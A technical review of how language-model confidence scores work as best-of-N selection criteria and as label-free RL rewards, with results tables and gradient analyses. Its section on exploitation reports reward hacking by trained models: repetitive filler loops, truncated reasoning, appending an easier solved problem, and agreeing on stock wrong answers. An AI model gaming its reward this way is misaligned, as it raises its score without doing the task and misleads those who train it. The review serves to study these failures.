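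Aggressive filtering needs a large pool of responses. In *Confidence Geometry Reveals Trace-Level Correctness in Large Language Model Reasoning*, Liu, Liu and Ran (2026) repeated the test with 128 responses per question from a 1.5-billion-parameter model. Keeping the top 10% by confidence in the last 2,048 tokens left only about 13 votes. Accuracy on science and maths questions from MMLU fell from 81.7% with the plain vote to 74.7%, and accuracy on GSM8K and MATH fell by about a point. Liu and colleagues then trained a small network to predict correctness from the full sequence of token confidences. Weighting votes by its output gave 82.4% on MMLU, but training the network requires labelled correct answers.

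Zhou and colleagues weight votes by rank, which is Borda voting with p = 1. With 256 responses per question, average accuracy was 78.71% for the plain vote, 79.45% with ranks based on the whole response, and 79.71% with ranks based on the last 500 tokens. GPT-OSS-20B gained nothing, which is consistent with its near-chance AUROC.

They also used the scores to decide how many responses to generate, because the scores perform better across questions. Their method keeps sampling until 32 responses have a logit gap above a threshold in their first 1,000 tokens, or until it has 256 responses. Easy questions reach 32 sooner. Together with the rank-weighted vote, this gave 79.54% accuracy with 82% fewer tokens. The threshold has to be set separately for each model.

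Voting accuracy is a poor measure of the quality of the underlying score. In an example from Zhou and colleagues, four of five responses share a wrong answer and score 1 each, while the correct response scores 2. The score ranks the correct response above the others, but the wrong answer still wins the weighted vote by 4 to 2.

### Choosing each reasoning step

Selection can also happen while the model is still writing. In *Improving reasoning at inference time via uncertainty minimisation*, Legrand, Kardos and colleagues (2026) sampled two, four or eight candidates for the next reasoning step, usually a paragraph. They kept the one with the highest average self-certainty, added it to the text, and repeated this for up to 40 steps.

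The experiments used Qwen and Llama models with up to three billion parameters. On MATH500, the stepwise method generally beat greedy decoding, and it matched or beat majority voting with a similar number of samples. It also helped on 100 school maths problems in Danish, where the models' baseline accuracy was much lower. Some of these comparisons favour the method. Two samples either agree or tie, so a majority vote between them is no better than a single response. Greedy decoding was also limited to 1,500 tokens, while the stepwise method could generate up to 300 tokens at every step.

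On 100 MATH500 problems, Legrand and colleagues had a three-billion-parameter Qwen model choose among 16 candidates per step and varied the number of steps at which it could choose. Accuracy was highest when selection stopped after the first few steps rather than continuing to the end. They suggest that the early steps set the plan for the solution, and that choosing by confidence at every later step over-optimizes the score.

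Picking the top response out of N gives an output distribution whose KL divergence from the model's own is at most log N − (N − 1)/N nats. The limit is 3.2 nats for 64 whole responses. For 16 candidates it is 1.8 nats, but in stepwise selection this limit applies at each step, so 20 steps can add up to about 37 nats. Stepwise selection can therefore optimize the score much more strongly than ordinary best-of-N, which may explain why it had problems with only 16 candidates.

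### From selection to reward

Group-relative training only compares responses to the same question, so the within-question AUROC is the most relevant selection result for choosing a reward. If the AUROC is close to 0.5 on the model to be trained, as it was for entropy on the Qwen3 models, the first updates carry almost no information about which responses are correct. Any improvement would then have to come from something else, such as more responses finishing in the required format. Because the results differ so much between models, a user should measure the AUROC on the model and questions they plan to use for training.

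A confidence measure's accuracy at picking the best response is less directly relevant to training than how well it ranks the whole group. Training uses every response in the group, but selection ignores the order of those below the top. Two measures that always agree on the best response can therefore still produce different updates. Published selection results also often leave out responses without an answer, which a training run has to handle.

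A good result in best-of-N selection is weaker evidence than a bad one about whether a score will work as a training reward. Best-of-64 shifts the output distribution by at most 3.2 nats of KL divergence. Training can shift it further, since an average of 0.01 nats per token adds up to 10 nats over a thousand-token response. Training can therefore produce high-scoring text that never appeared in the selection test, so researchers have to check during training whether the score still separates right from wrong answers.

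Majority voting consistently beats self-certainty on tasks with short answers, which is a reason to include the majority-vote reward in any comparison. This doesn't show that the reward will train a better model, because training can reinforce mistakes in the vote, unlike selection from a fixed set of responses. But if the accuracy of the responses a score selects falls between N = 16 and N = 64, the model is producing wrong responses that score highly before any training, and a reward based on that score would make them more common.

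## Training on a confidence score

The training algorithm converts the confidence scores of each group of rollouts into advantages, which set the direction and strength of the update. GRPO, the most common algorithm, usually works with rewards of 0 or 1. Unlike these rewards, confidence scores almost never tie.

### From scores to advantages

For a group of G rollouts with scores u₁ to u_G, the group-relative advantage of rollout i is:

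Aᵢ = (uᵢ − mean(u)) / std(u)

Zhao and colleagues use this formula in Intuitor, with self-certainty as the score. The table shows the calculation for two groups of four rollouts.

| Scores | Mean | Standard deviation | Advantages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24.00, 24.01, 24.02, 24.03 | 24.015 | 0.011 | −1.34, −0.45, 0.45, 1.34 |
| 20, 22, 24, 26 | 23 | 2.24 | −1.34, −0.45, 0.45, 1.34 |

Because constants and scale cancel, a difference of 0.01, which could come from one unusual word, moves the model as much as a difference of 2. (Software that divides by G − 1 when it computes the standard deviation gives ±1.16 and ±0.39 for both groups.)

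Nearly every question contributes a full-sized update when the reward is a confidence score. With a verifiable reward, a question drops out of the update if its rollouts are all right or all wrong, because their rewards are equal. A confidence score still gives the less confident rollouts negative advantages when all eight are correct, making them less probable. Rounding can also affect the update. Near 24, the 16-bit format bfloat16 has steps of 0.125, so it would store all four scores in the first row as 24, and there would be no update. It would store 24.06 and 24.07 as 24 and 24.125, which would then get opposite advantages.

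Agarwal and colleagues avoid this magnification by using RLOO, which subtracts the average reward of the other rollouts in the group and doesn't divide by the standard deviation. The first group in the table would get advantages between −0.02 and 0.02, and the second between −4 and 4. But questions with widely spread scores then dominate the update. These are often the questions with long responses, because the paper's rewards are sums over tokens.

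GRPO applies a rollout's advantage to each of its tokens. It also limits how far one batch can move the model, by comparing each token's new probability with its probability when the model sampled it. Prabhudesai and colleagues set this limit at 20%, so if a token has a positive advantage and a sampling probability of 0.5, raising its probability above 0.6 doesn't increase the objective further. In the formula that Zhao and colleagues give, GRPO also averages over the tokens of each rollout, so a token in a 1,000-token rollout has a tenth of the weight of one in a 100-token rollout. An unconfident long response therefore loses less probability per token than an unconfident short one.

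### An updating or a fixed scorer

The score can be computed by the model in training or by a frozen copy. If the model in training computes it, a rollout's score can rise because the response improved or because the scorer changed. But the same model scores the whole group, so a scorer change that raises every rollout's score equally leaves the advantages unchanged. A frozen copy always gives a particular response the same score, so scores are comparable between steps, but the trained model can learn to write text that the copy overrates.

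Zhao and colleagues compared a frozen scorer with an updating one, using self-certainty as the reward and 224 responses per update. The model learned to exploit the frozen scorer after about 100 steps, while training with the updating scorer stayed stable. After training with the updating scorer, self-certainty still separated correct from incorrect responses on MATH500, and separated them better than in a model trained on true labels. That comparison pools all the questions, so part of the separation may reflect question difficulty.

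An updating scorer can also lag behind the model. If the software splits a batch of rollouts into several smaller updates, the later updates use scores from an older version of the model. He et al. found that a single update per batch was most stable for four of their five rewards, while self-certainty was hardly affected.

### The KL penalty

Most training runs subtract a penalty of β times the KL divergence between the trained model and the original. Zhao et al. use β = 0.005, while Agarwal et al. and Prabhudesai et al. use 0.001. The table shows how the penalty affected Qwen2.5-3B trained with Intuitor on maths alone.

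| β | GSM8K | MATH500 | LiveCodeBench | CRUXEval-O |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 67.3% | 54.4% | 9.3% | 23.6% |
| 0 | 80.9% | 59.8% | 8.1% | 39.0% |
| 0.0001 | 79.3% | 61.6% | 9.0% | 36.4% |
| 0.005 | 79.2% | 61.2% | 15.3% | 41.6% |
| 0.01 | 80.3% | 61.8% | 13.0% | 39.4% |

The penalty made little difference on the two maths tests. On LiveCodeBench, the model improved only with the two larger penalties. The gain in code generation therefore depends on a setting that a user would need labelled programming problems to tune.

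A small penalty doesn't stop a model from concentrating its probability. For the log-probability reward of Agarwal and colleagues, the average objective is the negative trajectory entropy minus the penalty, which can be rearranged as:

−H(π) − β KL(π || π₀) = −(1 − β) H(π) − β H(π, π₀)

Here π is the trained model's distribution over responses, π₀ is the original model's, and H(π, π₀) is the cross-entropy between them. If β is below 1, the objective is highest when the model always writes the response that was most probable under π₀. The penalty affects which response the model writes but doesn't preserve any variety. If β is above 1, the optimal model's responses still vary. When β = 2, its distribution is the square of π₀, rescaled to sum to 1.

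GRPO weakens the penalty further by dividing scores by their standard deviation within the group. If that standard deviation falls from 2.24 to 0.011, as between the two groups above, each unit of score counts about 200 times as much, while the penalty stays the same.

### Reward or loss

Training can also use the score directly as a loss, by differentiating it and changing the parameters to raise it. When Zhao and colleagues did this with self-certainty, accuracy rose at first and then collapsed. Training was stable when they used self-certainty as a reward instead.

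When the score is used as a reward, the update can only make the sampled tokens more or less probable, whereas using it as a loss changes the whole distribution at every position. At the second position of "so five cents", where "ten" has a probability of 0.50 and "five" 0.40, maximizing self-certainty raises the logits of both words and lowers those of the other two words, whichever word was sampled. The model can keep raising its score by lowering the probabilities of tokens it would almost never write. These changes may not improve any response, but they alter parameters that the model uses for everything else. The loss also improves when the model becomes more confident in all its rollouts, whereas group-relative advantages depend only on differences between the rollouts' scores.

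Direct optimization sometimes works. Agarwal and colleagues minimized token entropy as a loss on a single sampled response per prompt. Average maths accuracy rose from 24.9% to 40.2%, using about a thirteenth of the computation of their reinforcement-learning runs. Average coding accuracy barely changed, from 22.3% to 22.8%.

The outcomes may differ because only the entropy gradient shrinks as a distribution becomes peaked, as described earlier. Neither group tested this by training the same model on each loss separately.

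The reward and the loss correspond to the two terms of the full gradient given earlier. For summed token entropy, Agarwal and colleagues' reinforcement-learning method follows the term for changes in which texts the model generates, and their loss follows the term for changes in a given text's score.

### The majority-vote theorem

He and colleagues prove what happens in the long run for one reward, the majority vote. Let p be the total probability of all responses that end in the majority answer. If the algorithm kept the current rewards fixed and fully balanced them against a KL penalty of strength β, the new probability would be:

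p* = p e^(1/β) / (p e^(1/β) + 1 − p)

The odds of the majority answer, p/(1 − p), grow by a factor of e^(1/β). A real update moves p only a fraction η of the way to p*, so the next probability is p + η(p* − p).

In the bat-and-ball example with β = 1, the odds of the answer "ten cents" rise from 1.67 to 4.53, so its probability rises from 0.625 to 0.819. The table shows three full updates.

| Answer | Start | After 1 | After 2 | After 3 |
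|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten cents (wrong) | 0.625 | 0.819 | 0.925 | 0.971 |
| Five cents (correct) | 0.250 | 0.121 | 0.050 | 0.019 |
| One dollar (wrong) | 0.125 | 0.060 | 0.025 | 0.010 |

With η = 0.1, the first update would take ten cents only to 0.644, but the direction is the same.

The theorem assumes that the majority answer never changes during training and, as stated in the main text, that p increases at every step. These assumptions are not enough, because p can keep increasing and still level off below 1. The proof in the appendix uses a stronger condition, that η never falls below some positive minimum.

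Under these assumptions, p converges to 1, and the remaining error eventually shrinks by a constant factor per step. He et al. give the factor as e^(−1/β), which applies only if every update is complete. Otherwise the factor is closer to 1 − η(1 − e^(−1/β)). For a small β such as 0.005, e^(1/β) is about 10⁸⁷, so p* is practically 1 and the speed of convergence depends almost entirely on η. This fits their finding that a penalty of 0.005 changed majority-vote training very little.

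In the limit, only the answer is deterministic, although He et al. call the policy itself deterministic. Responses that reach the majority answer keep their original proportions relative to one another, so a model could still derive ten cents in several ways.

To test the theorem, they trained separately on each of four MATH-500 problems, with 1,024 rollouts per step. The majority answer never changed, and its probability rose from 7–15% at the start to 98.5–99.8% after 50 steps. In one case, the error fell from 8.9% at step 20 to 0.2% at step 50, or by about 12% per step.

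That test provides little evidence about the usual group of eight rollouts. An answer with a probability of 12.7%, the starting value for one of the problems, would appear more than once in eight rollouts only 27% of the time. The early votes would be nearly random, and a different answer could take the lead.

The theorem also treats each question separately, although all questions share the model's parameters. If it described training fully, final accuracy on the training questions would equal the accuracy of the first majority vote. In Zuo and colleagues' results, described earlier, accuracy rose well above that level.

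He and colleagues found a more direct sign of learning across questions. They trained on each of six problems whose highest-scored rollout was mostly wrong, using mean log-probability as the reward. Two unseen problems nevertheless changed from wrong to right, though these were favourable cases because training on them individually had also corrected them. The effect can also be harmful. When they made 1,024 updates with a single set of majority votes, the reward reached its maximum and accuracy on three competition tests fell to zero.

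### Where other scores lead

The proof extends most easily to the cluster-share reward, which also favours the most common answer. One full update with β = 1 would raise the probability of "ten cents" from 0.625 to 0.716, compared with 0.819 under majority voting, because the other answers also get some reward. Repeated updates reach the same limit as under majority voting if one answer starts out more common than the others.

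A log-probability reward can favour a different answer from the majority vote. Suppose 60 different responses, each with a probability of 1%, reach answer A, while two responses with probabilities of 30% and 10% reach answer B. The majority vote favours A, which has 60% of the probability. The log-probability reward favours the single most probable response, which gives B.

Training on token entropy or self-certainty favors responses on which the model is confident, which may not be the ones it already produces most often. When self-certainty is a fixed reward, training on it can increase entropy. Zhang and colleagues' claim that it reduces entropy in a simplified model with separate parameters for every context therefore does not always hold for a fixed reward. Suppose a model starts 90% of its responses with "well" and 10% with "so". After "well", the next-token distribution is 0.97, 0.01,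 0.01, 0.01, and after "so" it is 0.499, 0.499, 0.001, 0.001. Self-certainty is higher after "so", as calculated earlier, so training makes "so" more common. Total entropy rises from 0.55 nats at the start to 0.71 nats once the model always starts with "so".

The theorem therefore describes answer-level rewards well but other rewards only roughly. The others usually make a model more certain, but not always of the answer it would have given most often.

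### Self-certainty compared with true labels

Zhao and colleagues trained several models on the 7,500 training problems in MATH, once with self-certainty and once with true labels. The table shows greedy accuracy on MATH500 and LiveCodeBench.

| Model | MATH500: untrained | True labels | Self-certainty | LiveCodeBench: untrained | True labels | Self-certainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 9.0% | 56.0% | 53.0% | 0.0% | 5.6% | 9.9% |
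| Qwen2.5-3B | 54.4% | 63.6% | 61.2% | 9.3% | 8.5% | 15.3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 63.6% | 75.0% | 75.0% | 2.6% | 20.0% | 19.0% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 67.4% | 75.8% | 77.0% | 22.0% | 29.6% | 30.0% |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 43.6% | 49.4% | 47.6% | 10.6% | 12.7% | 13.4% |
| OLMo-2-7B-SFT | 30.2% | 37.4% | 37.2% | 2.3% | 2.8% | 2.8% |

On maths, training on self-certainty worked almost as well as training on true labels. Qwen2.5-3B scored 61.2% with self-certainty and 63.6% with true labels, a gap of 12 questions out of 500. Each score has a standard error of about 2.2 points. A majority-vote reward also reached 63.6%. Raising the number of rollouts from 7 to 14 took self-certainty to 64.4%, so the number of rollouts mattered as much as the choice of reward.

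Zhao and colleagues emphasize that self-certainty generalizes better to code. The LiveCodeBench results for the two smallest Qwen models support this, but the advantage disappears in the larger ones. The 7B and 14B runs also used a simpler prompt, 16 rollouts and a lower learning rate, because training collapsed at the start with the original settings.

After ten steps of training on self-certainty, or 1,280 problems, the 3B model scored 61.8% on MATH500, slightly above its final 61.2%. With true labels, it learned more slowly, reaching 59.6% after ten steps, but kept improving. Faster early progress is therefore an advantage of self-certainty, though in this run further training did not raise the maths score.

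### Entropy and log-probability as rewards

Agarwal and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on 35,000 maths prompts and Eurus-2-7B-SFT, another open model, on 25,000 coding prompts, with four rollouts per prompt. The table gives averages over five maths and two coding benchmarks.

| Training signal | Maths | Coding |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 24.9% | 22.3% |
| Summed token entropy | 42.9% | 27.0% |
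| Sample log-probability | 41.6% | 26.4% |
| Frequency of the answer in the group | 40.7% | — |
| True labels, GRPO | 42.1% | 25.4% |
| True labels, RLOO | 43.9% | 27.5% |

The fairest comparison is with RLOO, because the entropy runs computed advantages the same way. Both confidence rewards came within about two points of RLOO on each average. Token entropy did slightly better than log-probability, although only log-probability follows the exact gradient of trajectory entropy. The difference is too small to favour either. Token entropy led by about four of the 83 competition problems in AMC, while log-probability was ahead on AIME.

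These rewards use no labels, but Agarwal and colleagues used a labelled validation set to decide when to stop each reinforcement-learning run. Someone without labelled problems would have to choose the stopping point another way.

Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct gained much less. Its average on the same maths benchmarks rose from 19.6% to 19.9% with token entropy and to 20.5% with log-probability. Training with true labels raised it to 25.6%. In predicting a person's values from their earlier statements, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct improved only from 65.9% to at most 66.3%. Agarwal and colleagues conclude that the method works only where the model's confidence already tracks correctness.

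### What the gains are made of

Prabhudesai and colleagues included two controls that help explain such results. One rewards a response only for using the required answer format, and the other gives each response a reward of 0 or 1 at random. The table shows the results for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, with their entropy method, RENT, in the last row.

| Reward | GSM8K | MATH500 | AMC | AIME | GPQA | Average |
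|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 90.6% | 76.2% | 42.3% | 11.0% | 31.1% | 50.2% |
| Random | 91.0% | 77.4% | 45.9% | 15.6% | 34.2% | 52.8% |
| Format only | 91.3% | 77.4% | 45.8% | 15.6% | 33.8% | 52.8% |
| Self-certainty | 92.9% | 78.3% | 52.5% | 20.0% | 33.7% | 55.5% |
| Majority vote | 93.3% | 82.2% | 52.1% | 17.2% | 34.6% | 55.9% |
| Token entropy | 91.1% | 82.3% | 51.8% | 27.0% | 36.5% | 57.7% |

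The format reward produced a gain about a third as large as the entropy reward's 7.5 points. Across all six models that Prabhudesai and colleagues tested, its gain was about half as large. Average accuracy rose from 39.9% before training to 42.7% with the format reward and 45.6% with the entropy reward. The entropy reward outperformed the format reward in 25 of the 30 combinations of model and benchmark, so it did more than teach the models to format their answers.

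The random and format rewards gave almost identical results on every benchmark, which is odd because a random reward contains no information about format. Some of the gain over the untrained model may therefore come from something other than the reward, such as how the researchers chose the checkpoint. Prabhudesai and colleagues suggest that with random rewards, the updates from correct responses add up while those from incorrect responses cancel out. But a random reward gives correct and incorrect responses alike an average advantage of zero, so in the basic policy gradient the updates from both cancel out.

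When Zhao and colleagues tried random rewards on Qwen2.5-3B, the model became much worse. Their usual learning rate of 3 × 10⁻⁵ is 30 times the one in RENT and would have let random updates change the model more. A random-reward control is therefore informative only if it uses the same model and settings as the method being tested.

RENT's results should also be read differently from Intuitor's, because Prabhudesai and colleagues trained and tested on the same questions for every benchmark except GSM8K, including the 30 problems in AIME. The training used no answers, so this is a legitimate way to improve responses to a fixed set of questions, but it doesn't show that the model would do better on new ones. On GSM8K, where the test questions were new, the entropy reward did better than the format reward on three models and worse on the other three. The one large gain was on Mistral-7B-Instruct,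 which rose from 38.1% to 49.2% with the entropy reward, compared with 39.3% with the format reward.

Several other results suggest that confidence rewards mainly help a model use abilities it already has. Qwen2.5-1.5B initially answered chat-style prompts with repetitive nonsense and got 0.2% on GSM8K. Intuitor raised this to 71.1%, a gain that must come largely from learning to respond coherently. The same method did not improve the near-zero accuracy of the Llama-3.2-3B base model. Zhang and colleagues trained with self-certainty and both kinds of entropy. They attribute the early gains mostly to better instruction-following and found little benefit for models that were already instruction-tuned.

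Another control reverses the reward. Wang, in *Entropy Maximization Alone Can Improve LLM Reasoning Performance*, discusses an experiment in which training Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B only to increase its entropy raised its MATH500 performance by about 25%. Agarwal and colleagues note that training on this objective alone eventually collapses. Still, if a model improves under both a reward and its opposite, the early improvement is weak evidence for either reward. This matters most for Qwen2.5-Math models, which Agarwal and colleagues used for their main maths results.

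If confidence rewards mostly make a model's existing abilities easier to use, they may help prepare it for training on labels. Zhao and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B for one epoch with self-certainty and then one with true labels, and the model scored 67.2% on MATH500. Two epochs with true labels gave 64.4%. The difference is 14 questions, so the experiment needs repeating. Averaging the advantages from self-certainty and true labels in a single epoch gave 63.2%, no better than labels alone.

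### Why the rankings disagree

Zhao and colleagues found that self-certainty worked better than entropy, and Prabhudesai and colleagues found the opposite. Their experiments differed in several ways, so the results could both be right.

Zhao and colleagues trained base models. Their 1.5-billion-parameter model often repeated itself before training, and an entropy reward strengthens that tendency. On the 3B model, accuracy peaked at a similar level with the entropy and self-certainty rewards. Over two epochs, it then declined with entropy but held steady with self-certainty, so the ranking of the two rewards depends on accuracy after the peak.

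Prabhudesai and colleagues started from an instruction-tuned 7B model that rarely had this problem, used a much lower learning rate, and trained on the test questions. Their ranking also depends heavily on AIME, where entropy solved about 8 of the 30 problems on average, self-certainty 6 and the majority vote 5. Without AIME, the averages are 65.6% for the majority vote, 65.4% for entropy and 64.4% for self-certainty. Each group compared its method with a rival's under settings chosen for its own experiments.

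He et al. tuned each reward separately on one model, which makes the comparison fairer. Self-certainty was more stable than entropy across most settings but improved performance less. This would explain both rankings, since a short run on an instruction-tuned model favours entropy and a long run on a base model favours self-certainty.

A user choosing between them should therefore tune each on the model and questions they plan to use, keep training past the first peak, and test on questions not used in training. They should also include the majority-vote reward in the comparison when answers can be extracted, since it matched or beat self-certainty on MATH500 in both groups' experiments.

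## How models exploit confidence rewards

A model exploits a confidence reward when training raises its score without making its answers more correct. This requires no intent. If a few rollouts happen to contain an easily predicted passage, they score higher than the rest of their group, so training makes such passages more common in the next batch.

A model exploits a confidence reward when it raises its score by changing the text around its answer or by no longer answering the question. In experiments, models have padded their responses with predictable text, left out uncertain reasoning and switched to an easier task. A model that becomes surer of a wrong answer, such as ten cents in the bat-and-ball problem, is still answering the question, so this isn't an exploit.

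### Predictable filler and repetition

Predictable filler improves scores that are averaged over tokens, so a model can raise its reward by restating the question or repeating a sentence. In the extreme case, the model repeats text in a loop where every token is almost certain. Mean token entropy and mean log-probability are then both close to zero, the best possible value for each.

Zhao and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-1.5B on maths problems with negative token entropy as the reward. Before this training, the model already gave a fair number of repetitive responses. After a few updates, it repeated the same character whatever the prompt.

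Group-relative advantages help explain why this happened so quickly. Suppose one of seven rollouts is a loop with a mean entropy of 0.01 nats, and the other six are close to 0.5. The loop gets an advantage of about +2.4, and the others get about −0.4 each. Once most rollouts are loops, the few ordinary responses rank last in their groups, so the reward doesn't push the model back toward them.

Under the entropy reward, the larger Qwen2.5-3B lost accuracy more slowly and wrote longer responses. Under the mean log-probability reward, the 1.5B model also learned to write longer responses before training became unstable.

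Self-certainty, by contrast, reduced the 1.5B model's repetitive output. Loops may score lower on self-certainty, but Zhao and colleagues do not report scores for them. The top-two gap offers less protection against repetition. When Jin and colleagues trained a model directly on 279 programming problems from LiveCodeBench, its repetition ratio reached 0.18 with the gap as the reward, compared with less than 0.05 for the other confidence rewards.

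### Truncated reasoning

A model can also raise its score by writing less. Shortening a response nearly always improves its sequence probability and sample log-probability, and it improves averaged scores if the removed tokens were less certain than the rest. A model that answers the bat-and-ball problem with just "ten cents" avoids the positions where a careful solution could continue in several ways.

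Zhao and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B with the sample log-probability as the reward, and response length and accuracy fell sharply. Jin and colleagues found that averaged scores can have the same effect. They trained DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B on 6,753 competitive programming problems in four separate runs, using self-certainty, token entropy, mean log-probability or the top-two gap as the reward. A fifth run used program tests instead. The table compares the runs and gives ranges across the four confidence rewards.

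| Measure | Early in training | Confidence rewards, step 100 | Test-based reward, step 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Response length, tokens | about 7,300 | 731–1,049 | about 5,300 |
| Density of reasoning words | 12.5 | 4.2–5.3 | 11.4 |
| Repetition ratio | 0.001 | 0.017–0.030 | 0.002 |
| Self-certainty, nats | 23.8 | 30.6–36.2 | 24.5 |

Responses became more repetitive even as they shrank, so a model can use both exploits at once.

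Accuracy on LiveCodeBench did not fall immediately. With token entropy, it peaked at 16.6% around step 30, above the 15.4% that the test-based reward reached at step 100. Some early shortening may have helped, because responses had averaged 7,300 tokens, close to the limit of 8,192, and many were probably cut off. With self-certainty, accuracy peaked at 15.2% around step 50, then fell to 9.3% by step 200, when responses averaged about 600 tokens. With the other three confidence rewards, accuracy ended between 13.3% and 13.9%, at steps 150 to 170.

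Maths performance also fell. When the reward was the top-two gap, the share of 2024 AIME problems that the model solved at least once in 32 attempts dropped from 76.7% to 60.0% between training steps 80 and 105. Models trained on confidence also stopped benefiting from a doubled length limit at test time, because they no longer used the extra length.

A control with random rewards suggests that the confidence rewards themselves caused the harm. In runs limited to about 16,000 tokens, training with the random reward gave 15.2% on LiveCodeBench, compared with 14.5% for the best confidence reward and 18.5% for program tests. The gap between the random reward and the best confidence reward is too small to show which is better, but the random reward also beat all four confidence rewards on both years of AIME that the study used.

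Self-certainty also became less informative about correctness as it rose. Jin and colleagues compared the self-certainty scores of correct and incorrect programs at step 105. Training on self-certainty had raised both sets of scores, and they overlapped more than in the model trained with program tests. But self-certainty stayed informative after training in Zhao and colleagues' MATH500 test, so this loss doesn't always occur early in training.

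### Substituting an easier task

A confidence score does not measure whether the text answers the prompt. A model could add "What is 2 + 2? The answer is 4" after its solution to the bat-and-ball problem, and these nearly certain tokens would raise any confidence score averaged over the whole response. This can work even better when the score covers only the last part or the last answer, because the hard problem is then not scored.

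Zhao and colleagues saw a model exploit self-certainty when a frozen copy of the original model computed the reward. Around step 100, the model in training began to append another problem, already solved, to its answer. Response length jumped and validation accuracy collapsed. Accuracy may have collapsed because the grader read the last answer in each response, which belonged to the wrong problem.

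Zhao and colleagues conclude that an updating scorer prevents this kind of exploitation, because training with one stayed stable, but their results with a larger model cast doubt on that. Even before training, Qwen2.5-7B would solve the given problem and then start on an unrelated one. It did this more often as training progressed under the original Intuitor settings, which used an updating scorer. The behavior stopped only after they changed the prompt, learning rate and number of rollouts together, so it is unclear which change mattered.

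Poor training data can encourage the same behaviour. Given incomplete questions, a model may become more confident in writing its own problem-like text than in answering. Zhao and colleagues report that this usually lowered benchmark scores only slightly, and that models recovered with cleaner data.

The majority-vote reward does not depend on wording, but a model can exploit it in a similar way. If a model answered "0" to every question, all its rollouts would agree and get the full reward. Results from He and colleagues suggest that something like this can happen. They measured how often the majority-vote reward matched the reward based on a known answer. For Qwen2.5-1.5B, this figure fell to nearly zero by step 200, which is possible only if almost all rollouts to almost every question agree on a wrong answer. Sharpening alone would have preserved the majority answers that were correct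 at the start, so the model must also have switched from correct answers to wrong ones. He and colleagues do not describe the responses, but a stock answer unrelated to the question would produce this pattern.

### Five rewards on one base model

He and colleagues also compared five rewards by training Qwen3-1.7B-Base for an epoch on DAPO-17k, a set of about 17,000 maths problems. By default they used eight rollouts per problem. During training they tracked response length, accuracy on three sets of competition problems, and whether the highest-scored response to each training problem was correct.

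| Reward | What happened |
|---|---|
| Sequence probability | Responses became too short |
| Token entropy, mean | Responses filled with repetition |
| Mean log-probability | Responses filled with repetition |
| Self-certainty | Accuracy declined slowly |
| Majority vote | Accuracy declined slowly |

Rewarding sequence probability biased models toward short responses, as expected. He et al. suggest that averaging the log-probability would probably reduce this bias. But their comparison already includes that reward, under the name "trajectory-level entropy", and it led to repetition instead of short responses.

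Neither self-certainty nor the majority vote collapsed within the epoch. One likely reason the majority vote did not collapse is that padding or shortening a response changes its reward only if the answer changes. He and colleagues attribute the stability of self-certainty to less aggressive sharpening. That explanation is incomplete, because GRPO rescales every reward to the same spread within a group. The difference must come from which responses self-certainty ranks highest, and they did not examine this.

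A model that declines slowly can still collapse. In a longer training run that combined the most stable settings from the tuning experiments, the model collapsed after about 1,000 steps, or four epochs.

### Fewer transition words

Models can lose useful reasoning before their responses become obviously short or repetitive. In *No Free Lunch*, Zhang and colleagues counted how often 14 transition words appeared, including "but", "wait", "suppose" and "alternatively", which often mark a point where the model checks its work or tries another approach. The next token is hard to predict at these points, so a response with fewer such points tends to get a higher confidence score.

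One study trained several models on the MATH training problems with a KL penalty of 0.005. With self-certainty as the reward, the frequency of transition words fell over 80 steps from 0.054 to 0.034 in Qwen3-1.7B and from 0.007 to 0.003 in Qwen2.5-3B. Zhao and colleagues had reported that the same reward made Qwen2.5-3B write longer and more detailed reasoning. These findings are compatible, since a model may write longer solutions while reconsidering its steps less often.

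Zhang and colleagues argue that losing these words helps at first and then hurts. An untrained model may reach the right answer but keep checking it until it runs out of tokens. In one example, Qwen3-1.7B found the correct remainder of a polynomial division after about 2,800 tokens, then kept generating text about how to write it until it reached the token limit. After 40 steps of training on token entropy, it solved the problem directly. After 80 steps, it made an arithmetic mistake and did not check it.

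A breakdown of the MATH500 answers from Qwen2.5-3B supports the first half of this account. The untrained model gave 291 correct answers, but 31 of them were not in the required format. After 20 steps of training on self-certainty, it gave 289 correct answers, all but one in the right format. Its score therefore rose although it solved no more problems. By step 40, the number of correct answers had fallen to 261. The paper gives 235, but the breakdown shows that the totals for correct and wrong answers are swapped.

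The evidence that losing transition words caused the later decline is weaker. In Qwen3-4B, the frequency of these words stayed at about 0.044 from step 20 to step 80, while MATH500 accuracy fell from 57.1% to 52.2%. Losing these words may be a result of the change in reasoning rather than its cause.

The table shows MATH500 accuracy at step 20 and step 80 with each reward. "Collapsed" means that training broke down.

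| Model | Untrained | Self-certainty | Mean log-probability | Token entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 52.4% | 58.3%, 45.4% | Collapsed by step 20 | 54.0%, collapsed |
| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | 63.6% | 62.1%, 49.6% | 57.9%, collapsed | 61.9%, collapsed |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 53.2% | 63.0%, 67.0% | 61.9%, 66.5% | 66.8%, 67.2% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 58.7% | 62.1%, 53.2% | 68.3%, 66.5% | 72.0%, 70.2% |
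| Qwen3-4B | 59.1% | 57.1%, 52.2% | 62.1%, 57.9% | 72.2%, 78.8% |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that confidence rewards do little for instruction-tuned models. Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct lost accuracy on MATH500 with every reward they tested. But the instruction-tuned Qwen2.5-7B improved when Prabhudesai and colleagues trained it on the test questions.

Zhang and colleagues attribute the difference to initial entropy. To test this, they averaged the weights of a base model and its instruction-tuned version in different proportions, then trained each mixture with self-certainty. Mixtures with up to 15% of the instruction-tuned weights had initial entropies between 0.49 and 0.83 and improved. Those with 20% and 100% had initial entropies of 0.44 and 0.38, respectively, and improved little or not at all.

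But mixing the weights also changes how well a model follows instructions before training, so the experiment does not isolate the effect of entropy. A mixture that already uses the right format has less to gain from learning it. High initial entropy also does not prevent later collapse. In He and colleagues' majority-vote runs, base models began with higher entropy than their fine-tuned counterparts but collapsed sooner.

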